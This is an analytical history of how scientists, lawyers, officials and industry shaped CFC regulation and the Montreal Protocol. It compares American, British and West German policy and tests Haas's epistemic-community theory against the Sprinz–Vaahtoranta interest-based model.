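In 1963 President Kennedy committed the federal government to developing a supersonic transport (SST), an airliner that would fly faster than sound. Scientists played a large part in the national debate over the project in 1970 and 1971. Senator Barry Goldwater, quoted in *Advice and Dissent*, accused the opponents of using scare techniques and complained that some of the same people had opposed the atomic tests at Bikini in 1946 and the hydrogen bomb in 1949.

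Supersonic airliners would leave their exhaust in the stratosphere. *Pollution of the stratosphere*, a review, describes an early study that estimated how much water vapour, carbon monoxide, nitrogen oxides and particles 500 of them would add. The researchers thought water vapour was the most likely threat to ozone. Other scientists soon became more worried about nitrogen oxides, which probably cause most natural ozone destruction. A large fleet might double the amount of these gases in the stratosphere. Congress asked the Department of Transportation to organise research across several disciplines and report by the end of 1974. The department set up the Climatic Impact Assessment Program (CIAP) in autumn 1971.

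CIAP estimated that 100 large aircraft flying at 20 kilometres would reduce the world's ozone by an average of 0.88 per cent. From 1977, revised reaction rates led modellers to predict that the aircraft would increase ozone, but further revisions in October 1980 brought back the predicted loss. By then the question was less urgent because manufacturers had not built the fleet, which Johnston, in *The atmospheric effects of stratospheric aircraft*, attributes to both environmental and economic reasons.

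CIAP mattered to CFC policy because it brought together people who could measure and model the stratosphere. Scientists had raised the alarm about aircraft, and Congress responded by funding the programme and setting a deadline. Aerospace research also produced part of the chlorine theory. Benedick recalls that Stolarski and Cicerone were studying the emissions of NASA's rockets in 1973 when they worked out how chlorine could destroy ozone.

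### From the first warning to the Clean Air Act

After Molina and Rowland published their hypothesis, a federal task force considered what to do about CFCs. *Synthetics, Latent Risks and Governmental Response*, a legal commentary, praised the task force's report for discussing how governments should regulate a substance when the data cannot settle whether it is dangerous. But in June 1975 the task force postponed its decision until the National Academy of Sciences had reported. The Academy is a private body that advises the federal government, mainly through committees of its National Research Council.

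*Additional Dates of Interest*, a timeline from the New Jersey Institute of Technology, shows how little regulators then relied on the Academy's policy advice. In September 1976 the Academy supported the Molina–Rowland hypothesis but recommended postponing regulation, yet in October the Food and Drug Administration and the EPA proposed a phase-out.

Environmental campaigners pressed federal agencies to restrict chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). In 1975 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) failed to persuade the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which thought the evidence insufficient. NRDC also petitioned the Environmental Protection Agency, and it presents the 1978 aerosol ban as the agency's response. Oregon had already banned CFC sprays in 1975. Scientists had given campaigners and officials a reason to act, but most of the pressure for this first round of regulation came from outside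 the National Academy of Sciences.

Congress then made CFCs easier to regulate and required continued research on ozone. Its 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act allowed the EPA to control any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated to affect the stratosphere", if the effect might reasonably be expected to endanger public health or welfare. The agency did not have to prove that damage had occurred. The amendments also required the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to run a continuing programme of research and monitoring, and the EPA to report to Congress every two years, even if an administration lost interest in ozone.

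### Who paid for the research

Government agencies, especially NASA and NOAA, paid for most of the early work on CFCs, according to Benedick. In 1976 NASA promised to assess their effect on ozone by September 1977. It used the Academy's 1976 report as its starting point, as Hudson (1977) explains in the resulting volume, *Chlorofluoromethanes and the Stratosphere*. Watson later organised the international assessment from NASA's Upper Atmosphere Research Program.

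The Academy's committees depended on the same agencies. The EPA requested the National Research Council's *Causes and Effects of Stratospheric Ozone Reduction* (1982) for its own report to Congress and paid for the study under contract. The committees finished in March 1982, three months past their deadline, so that they could consider the results of an international workshop held by NASA, NOAA and others. Michael McElroy, whom Haas counted as a member of the epistemic community, was one of five people on the chemistry committee. A retired DuPont employee sat on the commission above it. A fairly small group of people wrote these reports and drew on one another's work, so agreement among the reports is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of separate investigations.

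CFC manufacturers had started their own research programme in 1972, two years before Molina and Rowland's paper. According to *Effect of Chlorofluorocarbons on the Atmosphere* (Block, Magid and Ward, 1985), a summary for the Chemical Manufacturers Association, DuPont invited the world's producers to a seminar on the ecology of fluorocarbons. DuPont noted in the invitation that users were releasing nearly a billion pounds of the compounds a year, which must be either accumulating in the air or returning to the surface. Fifteen companies came and agreed to fund research.

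By June 1985 the manufacturers had reviewed about 580 proposals and committed $16.9 million to projects. Almost a third of the money went to atmospheric measurements, and $2.3 million went to laboratory studies of reaction rates. A panel with one voting member from each company chose the projects. Many of the projects were at universities, and the researchers published in refereed journals. The panel also drew on experience from CIAP and planned experiments jointly with government scientists.

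The manufacturers were paying for research that could ruin one of their products. The research was often useful, but they could also cite the need for more of it as a reason to postpone controls, whatever the eventual results. Block and colleagues set out the industry's position that the theory deserved serious concern, but that agreement had to rest on "convincing measurements and evaluations, not theory alone". They added that there was time to do the experiments without significant risk to the public. In one case, the manufacturers' money protected work that would damage their position. Benedick says that the British government stopped financing its scientists' Antarctic ozone work in 1985, for what he considered political reasons, and that the American manufacturers' association made up the shortfall.

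### The Academy's estimates

Between 1976 and 1984 the Academy published four main estimates of how much ozone would eventually disappear if the world kept releasing CFCs at roughly the current rate.

| Academy report | Eventual ozone loss | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 7.5% | |
| 1979 | 16.5% | A reaction that produces hydroxyl was faster than modellers had thought |
| 1982 | 5–9% | Reactions that remove hydroxyl were also faster |
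| 1984 | 2–4% | Further revisions to the reaction rates |

Most of the chlorine in the stratosphere at any given moment is bound up in hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, which do not destroy ozone. Hydroxyl (OH) frees chlorine by reacting with hydrogen chloride. In the late 1970s, laboratory workers found that hydroperoxyl (HO₂) reacts with nitric oxide to produce hydroxyl much faster than they had assumed. When modellers used the new rate, their calculations had more free chlorine and the predicted ozone loss roughly doubled. A few years later, other measurements showed that hydroxyl also disappears faster than assumed, for instance by reacting with nitric acid. More chlorine then stayed bound up in the models, and the predicted loss fell.

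Manufacturers funded some of this work. K. H. Becker at the University of Wuppertal in West Germany used their money to measure how fast hydroxyl reacts with peroxynitric acid, another reaction that removes hydroxyl. But the fall in the estimates is not by itself evidence that the sponsors biased the results. *Model Predictions*, a chapter of the international assessment, attributes the swings to better laboratory measurements of reaction rates and to reactions that modellers had overlooked. The aircraft forecasts had reversed twice for similar reasons.

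Some experts had doubted all along that a single figure for ozone depletion meant much. *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) contrasted the Academy's estimate of 16.5 per cent with a British government report's view that such estimates were of doubtful significance. A small total could also hide large changes at different altitudes. In one model run by Donald Wuebbles of the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, total ozone fell by only 2 per cent because a 30 per cent loss in the upper stratosphere was mostly offset by a 10 per cent gain lower down, where ozone is more abundant.

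Political concern fell along with the estimates of total ozone loss. By 1984 CFCs had become "a non-issue", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Studies Renew Anxiety About Fading Ozone* (1986), and Rowland complained that the industry had "jumped all over those low numbers". If American policy had simply followed the Academy's estimates, it would have become less strict in these years, so the revival of regulation needs another explanation.

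### The lawsuit

In October 1980, a year after the Academy estimated ozone loss at 16.5 per cent, the EPA gave notice that it was considering new rules. It called CFC emissions a significant and increasing threat to health and the environment, and said that large reductions were the only acceptable long-term strategy. The agency then issued no rules. It later explained that newer research had superseded the science in the notice and had shown that the physical and chemical processes were more complicated.

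NRDC sued the EPA in November 1984, when the Academy's estimate was at its lowest. It argued that the Clean Air Act required the agency to regulate once its head had judged CFCs a likely danger, and that the 1980 notice contained such a judgement. The Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which represented producers and users, joined the case as a defendant. In December 1985 the EPA and NRDC settled on a timetable, which Judge Charles Richey made an order in May 1986. The EPA had to propose rules, or explain why none were needed, by 1 May 1987 and reach a final decision by 1 November. The court later moved these deadlines to 1 December 1987 and 1 August 1988.

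The order did not specify what the EPA should decide. In *Evaluation of Litigation Risks in Relation to Government Decisions*, Colson and Kennedy (1987) advised John Negroponte at the State Department that, in their judgement, a decision to do nothing would not survive a legal challenge. A court would normally defer to the agency and overturn its decision only if it was arbitrary and capricious, but the agency's record already contained statements that ozone faced a large risk if CFC use continued at present levels.

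Scientific advice thus gained a force that scientists alone could not have given it. The EPA had included a pessimistic estimate in an official document, and litigants used that document to restrict the agency's options after the estimate had fallen. This partly supports Haas, who expected experts' ideas to last when institutions adopted them. But lawyers for a campaigning group enforced the idea, and the main pressure at this stage came from the court's timetable.

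*EPA to cut US CFC production to protect ozone in stratosphere*, a news report in *Science*, notes that the agency complied with the court order when it announced its proposals on 1 December 1987. The proposed rules, printed in the Federal Register (1987) two weeks later, contained the freeze and two cuts that governments had agreed to in Montreal.

### The EPA's risk assessment

The settlement gave the agency's staff a reason to build a detailed case, which they had already begun. An EPA report of April 1985, a working paper for the Vienna conference, projected that ozone would fall by 60 per cent by the middle of the twenty-first century if CFC production grew by 4.5 per cent a year, and by 26 per cent by 2075 if it grew by 2.5 per cent a year. A draft NASA report projected a loss of between 4.9 and 9.4 per cent over the next century.

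The two agencies disagreed mainly because they made different assumptions about future industrial emissions. NASA assumed that emissions would stay at the 1980 rate, which Wuebbles called "silly" because production had recently been growing by about 10 per cent a year. The EPA's report was the first to include growth. Many scientists thought its projections were too high, and Wuebbles's own were lower but showed the same trend. Part of the renewed alarm therefore came from officials who asked what would happen in a growing market, rather than from a new discovery about chlorine. The discovery of the Antarctic hole, a month after the EPA's report, increased the alarm.

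During 1986 the EPA held or took part in domestic and international workshops on the science, the effects of ozone loss and the economics of controls. It had agreed to do so in its settlement with NRDC, although some of the meetings took place before the judge signed his order. In August the EPA and UNEP published papers on health and environmental effects, including one by Daniel Dudek and Michael Oppenheimer of the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaigning organisation, on what those effects implied for policy. The EPA had also commissioned the RAND Corporation, a research institute, to forecast CFC markets. RAND expected output to grow by about 3 per cent a year for at least a decade.

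The risk assessment relied on a chain of estimates, from CFC use to cases of disease, and errors could enter at every step. Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, an activist newsletter, reported that the draft's cancer estimates had a wide margin of error. Lower CFC use could reduce the projected risks by 90 per cent, while faster growth could increase them fourfold. The draft became public before other scientists had finished reviewing it. The court order required the agency to ask its Science Advisory Board, by the end of October 1986, to meet and review the staff's work if necessary.

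Two EPA staff members, John Hoffman and Stephen Seidel, appear repeatedly in the records. Hoffman was senior editor of the final version of *Assessing the risks of trace gases that can modify the stratosphere* (Hoffman, Longstreth and Tirpak, 1987). Seidel was the agency's contact for the rules of December 1987. Both wrote for an issue of EPA Journal (1986) that also carried an article by Richard Barnett of the industry alliance. The UCLouvain chart names fourteen people but lists only the offices of these two. They had considerable influence over which findings reached decision makers and in what form, though they made no discoveries about stratospheric chemistry themselves.

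### The State Department's principles

Diplomats were following the lawsuit closely. In July 1986 Negroponte asked his department's lawyers to explain it. In a memorandum that passed through Benedick, Deborah Kennedy replied that domestic rules and international talks could proceed separately, but that "at some point it makes sense for them to come together".

The department brought them together that autumn. Its "Principles for an International Protocol on Stratospheric Ozone Protection" are dated 3 November 1986, according to the notes to *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*. On 28 November it formally authorised the negotiations, with the aims the American delegate presented in Geneva in December.

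Officials had a commercial reason for wanting a treaty as well as an environmental one. The Clean Air Act might require the EPA to regulate American companies even if no other country acted. A White House paper of May 1987 named avoiding this disadvantage to American industry as an important objective of the negotiations. The industry may have shared this commercial motive. The Alliance accepted international controls in September 1986, four months after the judge's order. Benedick attributes the change to the growing scientific consensus, but the timing is also consistent with a commercial motive, because the Alliance was a party to the lawsuit and knew that the agency had to decide within fourteen months.

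At this stage, the pressure for action on ozone came from officials in the State Department and the EPA. They could justify their aims with the scientists' findings and use the court's deadline to explain why other departments should not wait.

### The dispute of 1987

Other departments began to object when the talks approached final terms. Several Cabinet agencies asked the Domestic Policy Council, a White House committee, to review the American position because of its economic effects. The council met on 20 May 1987. Its papers, in the Reagan Library's *05/20/1987 (2:00pm) Domestic Policy Council Meeting re Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), list three presenters: Watson from NASA, Benedick from the State Department, and Henry Habicht, who oversaw environmental litigation at the Justice Department.

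The agencies agreed on a freeze. Some wanted the first cut of 20 per cent to take effect only if governments voted for it after a scientific review in 1990. The agencies also disagreed about whether to schedule a further cut of 30 per cent, and whether governments should have to vote to start it or to stop it. These objections were more moderate than outright opposition to a treaty, but requiring another vote before each cut could have prevented any cuts.

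Opponents could also point to real gaps in the science. A background paper by the White House budget office noted that measured ozone above 35 kilometres exceeded the models' figures by as much as 30 to 50 per cent. The main network of ground stations showed no downward trend. Satellites and a smaller group of stations did show one, but ageing sensors, a volcanic eruption or changes in the sun might have caused it. Nobody had established what caused the Antarctic hole. Watson's presence gave a leading member of Haas's community direct access to the Cabinet, but the written evidence it received was far from consistent.

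Supporters of the existing position used several other arguments. The Council on Environmental Quality, which advised the president, warned on the day of the meeting that it was "quite late for a reversal" of a policy that agencies had already negotiated among themselves. The president's economic advisers judged that the benefits of the first steps far exceeded the costs. Two weeks later, Colson and Kennedy advised that a decision not to regulate would fail in court.

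Benedick remembers the dispute as an attempt to undo the policy and remove him as chief negotiator. He says that opponents belittled the danger, and that their claims included the idea that people could protect themselves with cowboy hats and sunglasses. The press ridiculed the suggestion, and it angered Congress. American industry stayed out of the campaign, so the officials who said they were protecting the economy did not have the manufacturers' support.

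President Reagan settled the matter by reaffirming strong controls. Benedick attributes the decision to the backlash from Congress, scientists, the press and the public. But he was the negotiator whose job was at risk, so he had reason to remember his opponents' weakest arguments, and the council's papers show that Reagan's advisers also had economic and legal grounds for the decision. Both grounds depended on scientists, whose estimates were the starting point for the economists' figures and the lawyers' record, but Reagan still had to overrule the Cabinet departments that remained unconvinced.

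## Why did the same science move some governments sooner than others?

Every government had access to the research behind the American position, and European scientists had done part of it, but governments acted on it at very different times. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. By May 1987 West Germany was aiming to eliminate CFCs by 2000, but Britain did not ask for cuts much deeper than those in the Montreal Protocol until October 1988.

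Haas's method requires this kind of comparison. If experts changed what governments wanted, the first governments to move should be those that gave experts the best access. But some countries may also have demanded more proof before they regulated, had a more worried public, or had CFC producers to protect.

### Britain's advisers

Britain was slow even though scientists had good access to its government. Lord Kennet, a former minister, recalled in a debate that Martin Holdgate had long reported directly to the Secretary of State for the Environment from a central pollution unit (Hansard, 1988). In March 1987 William Waldegrave told MPs that the Department of the Environment was helping a UNEP committee to assess scenarios for ozone loss and would be able to test scenarios on a computer model that researchers were developing in Cambridge (Hansard, 1987). The department also had its own panel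 of scientists, the Stratospheric Ozone Review Group.

The department paid for research mainly to get policy advice and left basic science to the research councils, as a minister explained in Hansard (1988). The review group called the support for fundamental research "quite inadequate" in its second report and noted that most scientific initiatives since 1985 had come from other countries. British ministers therefore had plenty of people to interpret the evidence, but less new evidence from British research.

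Industry also had access. Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of two British producers of CFCs, had an observer on the review group, and the department kept in close touch with producers and users during the Montreal negotiations, according to Hansard (1987). Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, names ICI and DuPont among the firms that helped shape governments' negotiating positions. There is little sign that ICI influenced the scientists. A witness quoted in McSpotlight's *Day 011* (1994), a court transcript, knew of no attempt to lobby the group's members to change their evidence. The group also later recommended much deeper cuts than the treaty required. If ICI slowed British policy, it probably did so through officials.

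Ministers' answers to Parliament show how the group's advice and the government's position developed.

| Parliamentary record | Stratospheric Ozone Review Group | British government |
|---|---|---|
| Hansard, 26 June 1987 | Has completed its first report | Gives Parliament the summary and expects publication in August |
| Hansard, 26 October 1987 | Has been asked for a new assessment in 1988 | Accepts that the evidence "points strongly" to CFCs over Antarctica, but finds the global implications "still unclear" |
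| Hansard, 20 July 1988 | Has released a summary of its second report, recommending an 85% cut | Takes "very careful note" and waits for the full report |
| Hansard, 25 October 1988 | Has published the second report | Has adopted a worldwide cut of at least 85% as its aim and is pressing the Community to agree |

The group finished its first report before the Montreal meeting, but the report did not lead Britain to support deep cuts. The second report clearly affected the content of policy. The group had calculated that, to stop chlorine building up in the atmosphere, emissions must fall by 77 per cent for CFC-11 and 85 per cent for CFC-12, according to Hansard (1988). The group also warned that chlorine in the stratosphere would double within fifty years even under the Montreal cuts. The government took its target directly from the scientists' work, which is the kind of influence Haas had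 in mind. But ministers had known the figure since at least July, so the report alone does not explain why they adopted it in October.

Meanwhile, a House of Lords committee had put the figure before Parliament. For its inquiry into how the European Community should carry out the Protocol, the committee relied on scientific evidence already given to a Commons committee, and it printed the review group's summary in its report. The Lords committee concentrated on the politics, with advice from Nigel Haigh, the specialist who later corrected parts of Haas's account. It wanted to strengthen the Protocol and stop producers from diverting unsold CFCs to export markets. The government had announced its new target by the time the Lords debated the report on 20 October. The inquiry may have added to the pressure on ministers, but it mostly passed on advice they already had.

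### Thatcher's turn in 1988

At the end of September 1988 Margaret Thatcher warned about global warming in a speech to the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences. Within days, her government announced its 85 per cent target. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *MT's private files for 1988*, an archive's introduction to her papers, gives two reasons for her new interest in the environment. Her scientific background, which included a chemistry degree, made her more alert to such issues than almost any other British politician of the time. She was also looking for new subjects, because she expected voters to care about different things once economic problems no longer dominated debate.

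The files from the following weeks show both motives. On 16 October Thatcher's private secretary told the environment department that she wanted to stimulate more international initiatives. On 7 November Nicholas Ridley, the environment secretary, sent her a minute proposing an international conference on CFCs. The catalogue entry in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Environmental Affairs* (2016) summarises the proposal's aim as "to gain credit for environmental leadership in controlling CFCs". Haas expected some officials to consult experts for political reasons, so his theory can accommodate a politician who uses experts' advice to win credit. But it cannot predict when a politician will find that advice useful.

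The target had also become cheaper to meet. Aerosols made up about 60 per cent of British CFC use, and the aerosol industry had announced that it would phase out CFCs for non-essential uses by 1989. Lord Cranbrook, who introduced the Lords debate, attributed this to growing public awareness of the danger and customer demand for alternatives. ICI had scheduled a rapid increase in its spending on substitutes by March 1988, according to Hansard (1988). Abatement costs could therefore also explain why Britain changed its position at about this time. They explain less well why Britain chose not to make the same easy cut in aerosols in the preceding years, when it could have done so.

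Thatcher accepted the scientists' view of the danger but still preferred markets to regulation. At the London conference in March 1989, she ruled out a legal ban on CFCs for the time being and asked customers to buy substitutes, according to Matheson's (1989) radio report, *PM Thatcher ruled out legal ban of CFC's for the time being*. In Haas's terms, her causal beliefs had changed more than her principles.

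### West Germany

The West German case matters more for the Montreal Protocol, because Bonn changed its position before the treaty was signed. Grundmann argues in *Konkurrierende Netzwerke* that the Community's eventual agreement to far-reaching controls made the Protocol possible, and that the West German government's change of position was especially important in bringing it about. West Germany may have been more willing than Britain from the start. Central College's *ozone diplomacy* (2019), a student essay based on Benedick's work, lists West Germany with Denmark and the Netherlands among the supporters of a 1985 resolution to continue work on controls.

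If any expert persuaded Bonn, it was probably Paul Crutzen, an atmospheric chemist at the Max Planck Institute whom Haas counted as a member of the epistemic community. Crutzen had shown in 1970 how nitrogen oxides destroy ozone. Grundmann names him among the committed scientists who were especially successful at alarming the public and politicians, but gives no example of a minister changing policy on his advice. Crutzen's presence in West Germany is weak evidence alone that he influenced its policy. Joseph Farman, the only other member of Haas's community at a European research institute, worked in Britain, and the British government was not an early supporter of controls despite his discovery of the ozone hole.

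Crutzen later gained a formal role as an expert member of the inquiry commission on protecting the atmosphere, which the West German parliament set up in October 1987. Members of parliament and outside experts sat on it together. In November 1988 the commission published an interim report that recommended going well beyond the Montreal cuts. Such a commission gives scientists more influence than a hearing does, because they help write the recommendations and politicians from several parties then have to defend them. Since parliament created it a month after the Montreal meeting, the commission can help explain why West Germany then pressed for a faster phase-out, but not the position of May 1987.

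An earlier environmental crisis may have made the West German government readier to act. *Summary Report No. 42*, a study of German policy on acid rain, describes how damage to forests led to strict domestic rules on air pollution. West German officials then tried to spread those rules through the European Community and a United Nations body, so by the time CFC negotiations began, they had experience of regulating at home first and then asking their neighbours to follow. Voters also mattered, as the Greens had been in parliament since 1983, and Kennet contrasted Britain with France and Germany, where governments had faced trouble from "militant Greens". Both the forest damage and the Greens could have made politicians more receptive to chemists' findings on CFCs, though neither had any bearing on the chemistry itself.

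### France and the European Community

There is much less evidence about France. The only interview in France that *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* cites was with Holdgate, who was British. For French research, it refers readers to a list that the environment ministry issued in 1989. The best-known story about French policy comes from Benedick, who told the Senate that American negotiators had come across an official Community instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, the French producer. He also said that company executives often served on official European delegations. Benedick was negotiating against these delegations, so he had a reason to emphasize the company's role. If his account is accurate, it shows how close the company was to the people drafting the Community's position, but not what French scientists were telling ministers.

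The Community's procedures also make it hard to judge what each European government wanted. In January 1982 the member states authorised the European Commission to join the talks on an ozone convention, according to the Commission's *Annexes to COM(1984)549* (1984). The environment ministers discussed the Community's stance in March 1987 and expected to discuss it again in May, according to Hansard (1987). They worked by consensus, so the most reluctant member could hold back the rest, and a cautious Community statement is poor evidence of what the West German or Danish government believed.

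In its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1982)307* (1982), the European Commission concluded, after a workshop in Brussels in November 1981, that advances in theory and observation had not substantially changed the uncertainties, and it advised against changing policy. The memorandum also notes that European producers had been supplying the Commission's figures for CFC production and sales since 1976. Benedick believed that the companies' data had distorted European policy. But the Commission's conclusion was not unusual at the time. The US National Academy of Sciences had just cut its estimate of ozone loss, and the EPA was not issuing new rules either.

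Member states changed course at different times after Montreal. In June 1988 the Community's environment ministers were still calling for more research and voluntary reductions. By November Britain was urging its partners to go further, and in March 1989 the New York Times reported that twelve European nations would ban the chemicals. The consensus rule had protected the old position only while Britain kept resisting.

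### The American campaign abroad

American ambassadors and visiting scientists took the case for controls to European governments in what Grundmann calls an aggressive campaign, so these governments did not have to depend on their own scientists for advice. In a letter that Benedick attached to his briefing of June 1987, Shultz wrote that he, his deputy, the head of the EPA and ambassadors had all put the American case to senior foreign officials. He thought this had "contributed to the evolution of policy in many countries".

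Negroponte (1987), in *Ozone Negotiations Letter to Attorney General Meese*, made the stronger claim that many countries had changed their positions mainly because of the State Department, the EPA's Lee Thomas, and the United States Information Agency, which ran the government's publicity abroad. Negroponte and Shultz were both trying to stop other departments from weakening the American position, so they had good reason to describe the campaign as a success. Neither gave visiting scientists the main credit, although Shultz thought research by NASA and NOAA was largely responsible for the growing international agreement about the threat.

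American officials also campaigned through the United Nations. *Ozone Protection Negotiations* (Negroponte 1987) reports that in February 1987 they urged Mostafa Tolba to take an active part in the talks. The campaign continued after governments signed the treaty. In October 1987 the State Department cabled American embassies, asking them all to encourage their host governments to join the Protocol, and in December it cabled them again with instructions to pass on the new findings from Antarctica.

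American environmental groups, above all the NRDC, worked separately from the diplomats and began campaigning in Europe and Japan, where local groups had been largely passive on CFCs. British officials regarded this as interference in their country's internal affairs. In April 1987 the British government asked Washington to restrain the activists, and Benedick, whose account Grundmann quotes, took the request as a sign of their success.

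The request shows that the campaign had become a nuisance to ministers, but British policy did not change substantially for another eighteen months. West Germany and Japan, by contrast, credited American approaches with making them reconsider. These governments heard much the same American case, so their different reactions must stem partly from their own politics.

### Public attention

Newspaper coverage is a rough measure of public attention to ozone. In *Transnational Environmental Policy*, Grundmann followed American and German policy over twenty years. He found only two reports on ozone in the German press in the weeks before governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, against eight in the New York Times alone. He argues that the country leading a negotiation tends to be the one whose public expects the most of it. Later climate talks fit the pattern, with the roles reversed. He counted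 158 reports in the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung and 83 in the New York Times around four climate conferences between 1995 and 2001.

The figures help explain why American officials faced so much pressure in 1987. They do not explain West Germany, where by May the government had begun working towards a phase-out, even though newspapers were still paying little attention that September. The count could also miss broader environmental concerns, such as concern about forests, that politicians might take into account when considering CFCs.

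Press coverage may also follow policy. Lang recalled that the American delegation was courting the media, so the government's strong position may have led to some of the eight articles. Between 1977 and 1985, before those articles appeared, there were very few stories about ozone depletion in the United States, Britain, China and the Soviet Union, according to Dialogue Earth's account of the official United Nations history of the issue. Congress strengthened the Clean Air Act and governments negotiated the Vienna Convention in those years without much public pressure.

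Public attention seems to have mattered more in Britain in 1988. Cranbrook spoke of "widespread public recognition" of the danger, and shoppers and aerosol companies were abandoning CFCs before the government adopted its new target.

### Standards of proof and producers

Haas cites several comparative studies of regulation, including David Vogel's *National Styles of Regulation* (1986), which contrasted the informal cooperation between British officials and firms with the more adversarial American system. British politicians recognised a similar difference. Lord Bridges, who had lived in the United States when it banned CFC sprays, told the House of Lords that the British disliked hasty decisions. "We prefer convincing standards of proof", he said, but wondered whether this was always right.

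How much proof each government required explains the timing of its decisions better than its access to scientists does. The Clean Air Act let American officials act on a reasonable expectation of harm, and the West German delegate argued in April 1987 that proof would come too late to be useful. The British government still thought the global implications unclear in October 1987, but accepted the need for deep cuts a year later, when the evidence was stronger. A country's long-standing standard of proof can therefore explain a sudden change of policy, provided that the evidence had come to meet that standard.

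This argument risks being circular. A historian who sees Britain move late may conclude that it demanded more proof, and then use that demand to explain the delay. The risk is smaller for the United States, which wrote its standard into law in 1977, well before the events it helps to explain. Bridges, however, was looking back on Britain's position after the government had changed its mind. In the same debate, Kennet called politics "the art of taking good decisions on insufficient evidence", and thought that the government had used the search for better science as an excuse.

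Producers' interests alone do not explain why some governments moved earlier than others, since the United States had DuPont, West Germany had Hoechst, Britain had ICI and France had Atochem. American threats to restrict trade do not explain why West Germany moved before Britain either, because they applied to all the European producers. Officials in each country may have given different weight to the companies' views. ICI's seat on the review group and Benedick's story about Atochem suggest close relations between companies and officials in Britain and France, but a retired DuPont employee also sat on the American commission that oversaw the Academy's 1982 report. Nobody has measured these relationships in the same way in each country.

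Opinion was also divided within governments. Grundmann argues that every country had supporters and opponents of regulation, and that the balance between them varied. The US government was divided along the same lines as the negotiators. Negroponte writes in *Negotiations to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* that in April 1987 officials at the White House budget office and the Commerce and Interior departments wanted to accept the Community's proposal for a cut of only 20 per cent. Had they won, the United States might have seemed as cautious as Britain, even though its scientists and their evidence would have been the same.

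## Can national costs and benefits explain which states supported controls?

The political scientists Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta proposed a simpler explanation than standards of proof or divided cabinets. They argued that a government supports strict rules when ozone loss would harm its people badly and giving up CFCs would cost it little. They set out this model in *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy* (Sprinz and Vaahtoranta, 1994), published in *International Organization* two years after Haas's article on ozone. The model treats each state as a single actor and is meant to predict the state's initial negotiating position rather than the final text.

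### Vulnerability and abatement cost

The model has two variables, abatement cost and ecological vulnerability, which is the damage a country would suffer from the environmental problem. Each can be low or high, which gives four types of country.

| | Low ecological vulnerability | High ecological vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| **Low abatement cost** | Bystanders | Pushers |
| **High abatement cost** | Draggers | Intermediates |

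Pushers have much to lose from the problem and can act cheaply, so they demand strict rules. Draggers would have to pay a lot to prevent damage that would mostly fall on others, so they resist. Intermediates want protection but are reluctant to pay its high cost. Bystanders could comply cheaply but have little reason to act. The model places intermediates and bystanders between pushers and draggers, but does not predict which of them would support stricter rules.

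For ozone, Sprinz and Vaahtoranta measured vulnerability by national rates of skin cancer. They expressed abatement costs as a share of national income to compare the relative effort required of small and large economies. They also based their assessment on what decision makers knew in the early 1980s. It became clear only after the Montreal meeting that ozone was thinning most towards the poles, so they did not count Norway's latitude as a reason for its government to worry.

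Skin cancer rates are a rough measure because they depend on skin colour, time spent in the sun and how well doctors record the disease. A high rate shows that many people already get skin cancer, but not how much more ultraviolet light would reach them if ozone declined. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta acknowledged that the disease has other causes, but said they had too few countries to separate these statistically.

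### How well the model fits

In a later summary, *National Self-interest*, Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (2002) judged that the predictions for ozone had been "largely borne out". The table compares the conduct of the main industrialised countries with the four types.

| Country | Conduct in the negotiations | Comparison with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Finland, Norway, Sweden | Proposed controls on CFCs in 1983; wanted deeper cuts to happen by default in 1987 | Behaved like pushers |
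| Canada | Also wanted cuts by default | Behaved like a pusher |
| Britain, France, Italy | Led the Community's resistance to early cuts | Behaved like draggers |
| Japan | Wanted the deeper cut to require a vote | Behaved like a dragger |
| Austria, Netherlands | Austria wanted cuts by default; a Dutch expert proposed treaty controls on CFC uses in 1984 | No skin cancer data for the mid-1970s |
| West Germany | Aimed by May 1987 to eliminate CFCs by 2000 | Classed as a dragger, but came to support large cuts |
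| United States | Proposed cuts of up to 95 per cent | Classed as an intermediate, but came to support large cuts |

The two poor fits are serious because both countries did so much to make a strict treaty possible.

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta can explain part of the West German case by falling costs. Technical progress makes substitutes cheaper, which can turn a dragger into a supporter of controls, and a country that expects to sell substitutes gains from strict rules abroad. They cite Benedick's observation that West Germany announced a phase-out by 1995 after its government concluded that alternatives were nearly ready for almost every use. But that announcement came in 1990, and the cost of substitutes was still uncertain in 1987, when Bonn had already changed course for domestic reasons. If a scholar lowers the estimate of a country's costs only after seeing its government support controls,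 the model can fit any outcome. Estimating costs before the policy changes would avoid this problem.

The American case shows a weakness in the model's categories. The model classes a country as an intermediate if it has high vulnerability and high costs, but does not compare the two. A country whose expected benefits are a hundred times its costs therefore falls in the same category as one that would barely break even.

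The model has done less well on other problems. For acid rain in Europe, it explained only the pushers' policies well. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta report that when Rowlands applied it to climate policy, 11 of 24 countries acted as predicted. Guessing at random among the three possible predictions would have got about eight right. Schuster's undergraduate thesis, *Explaining the Negotiating Positions of Countries Within the Paris Agreement* (2018), found that the model's predictions were accurate about a third of the time.

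### The American calculation

On 15 May 1987, five days before the Domestic Policy Council discussed the negotiations, the president's Council of Economic Advisers sent it a short memorandum comparing the costs and benefits of controls. In *Ozone Background Paper*, Moore (1987) estimated that a freeze followed by a 20 per cent cut would prevent about 992,900 deaths from skin cancer among Americans then alive or born by 2075. He valued these lives at $1,328 billion after discounting, or about $1.3 million each. The controls would cost at most $13 billion, so the benefits were about a hundred times the costs. He left out cataracts, non-fatal cancers and all damage to crops and materials. Including them would have raised the ratio.

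A further cut of 30 per cent would save another 78,700 lives, worth $106 billion. Moore thought this cut was also justified, but with a much smaller ratio of benefits to costs. The first steps therefore provided about 93 per cent of the lives saved. The departments mostly accepted those steps, for which the memorandum made a very strong case. They were fighting about the further cut, for which its case was weaker.

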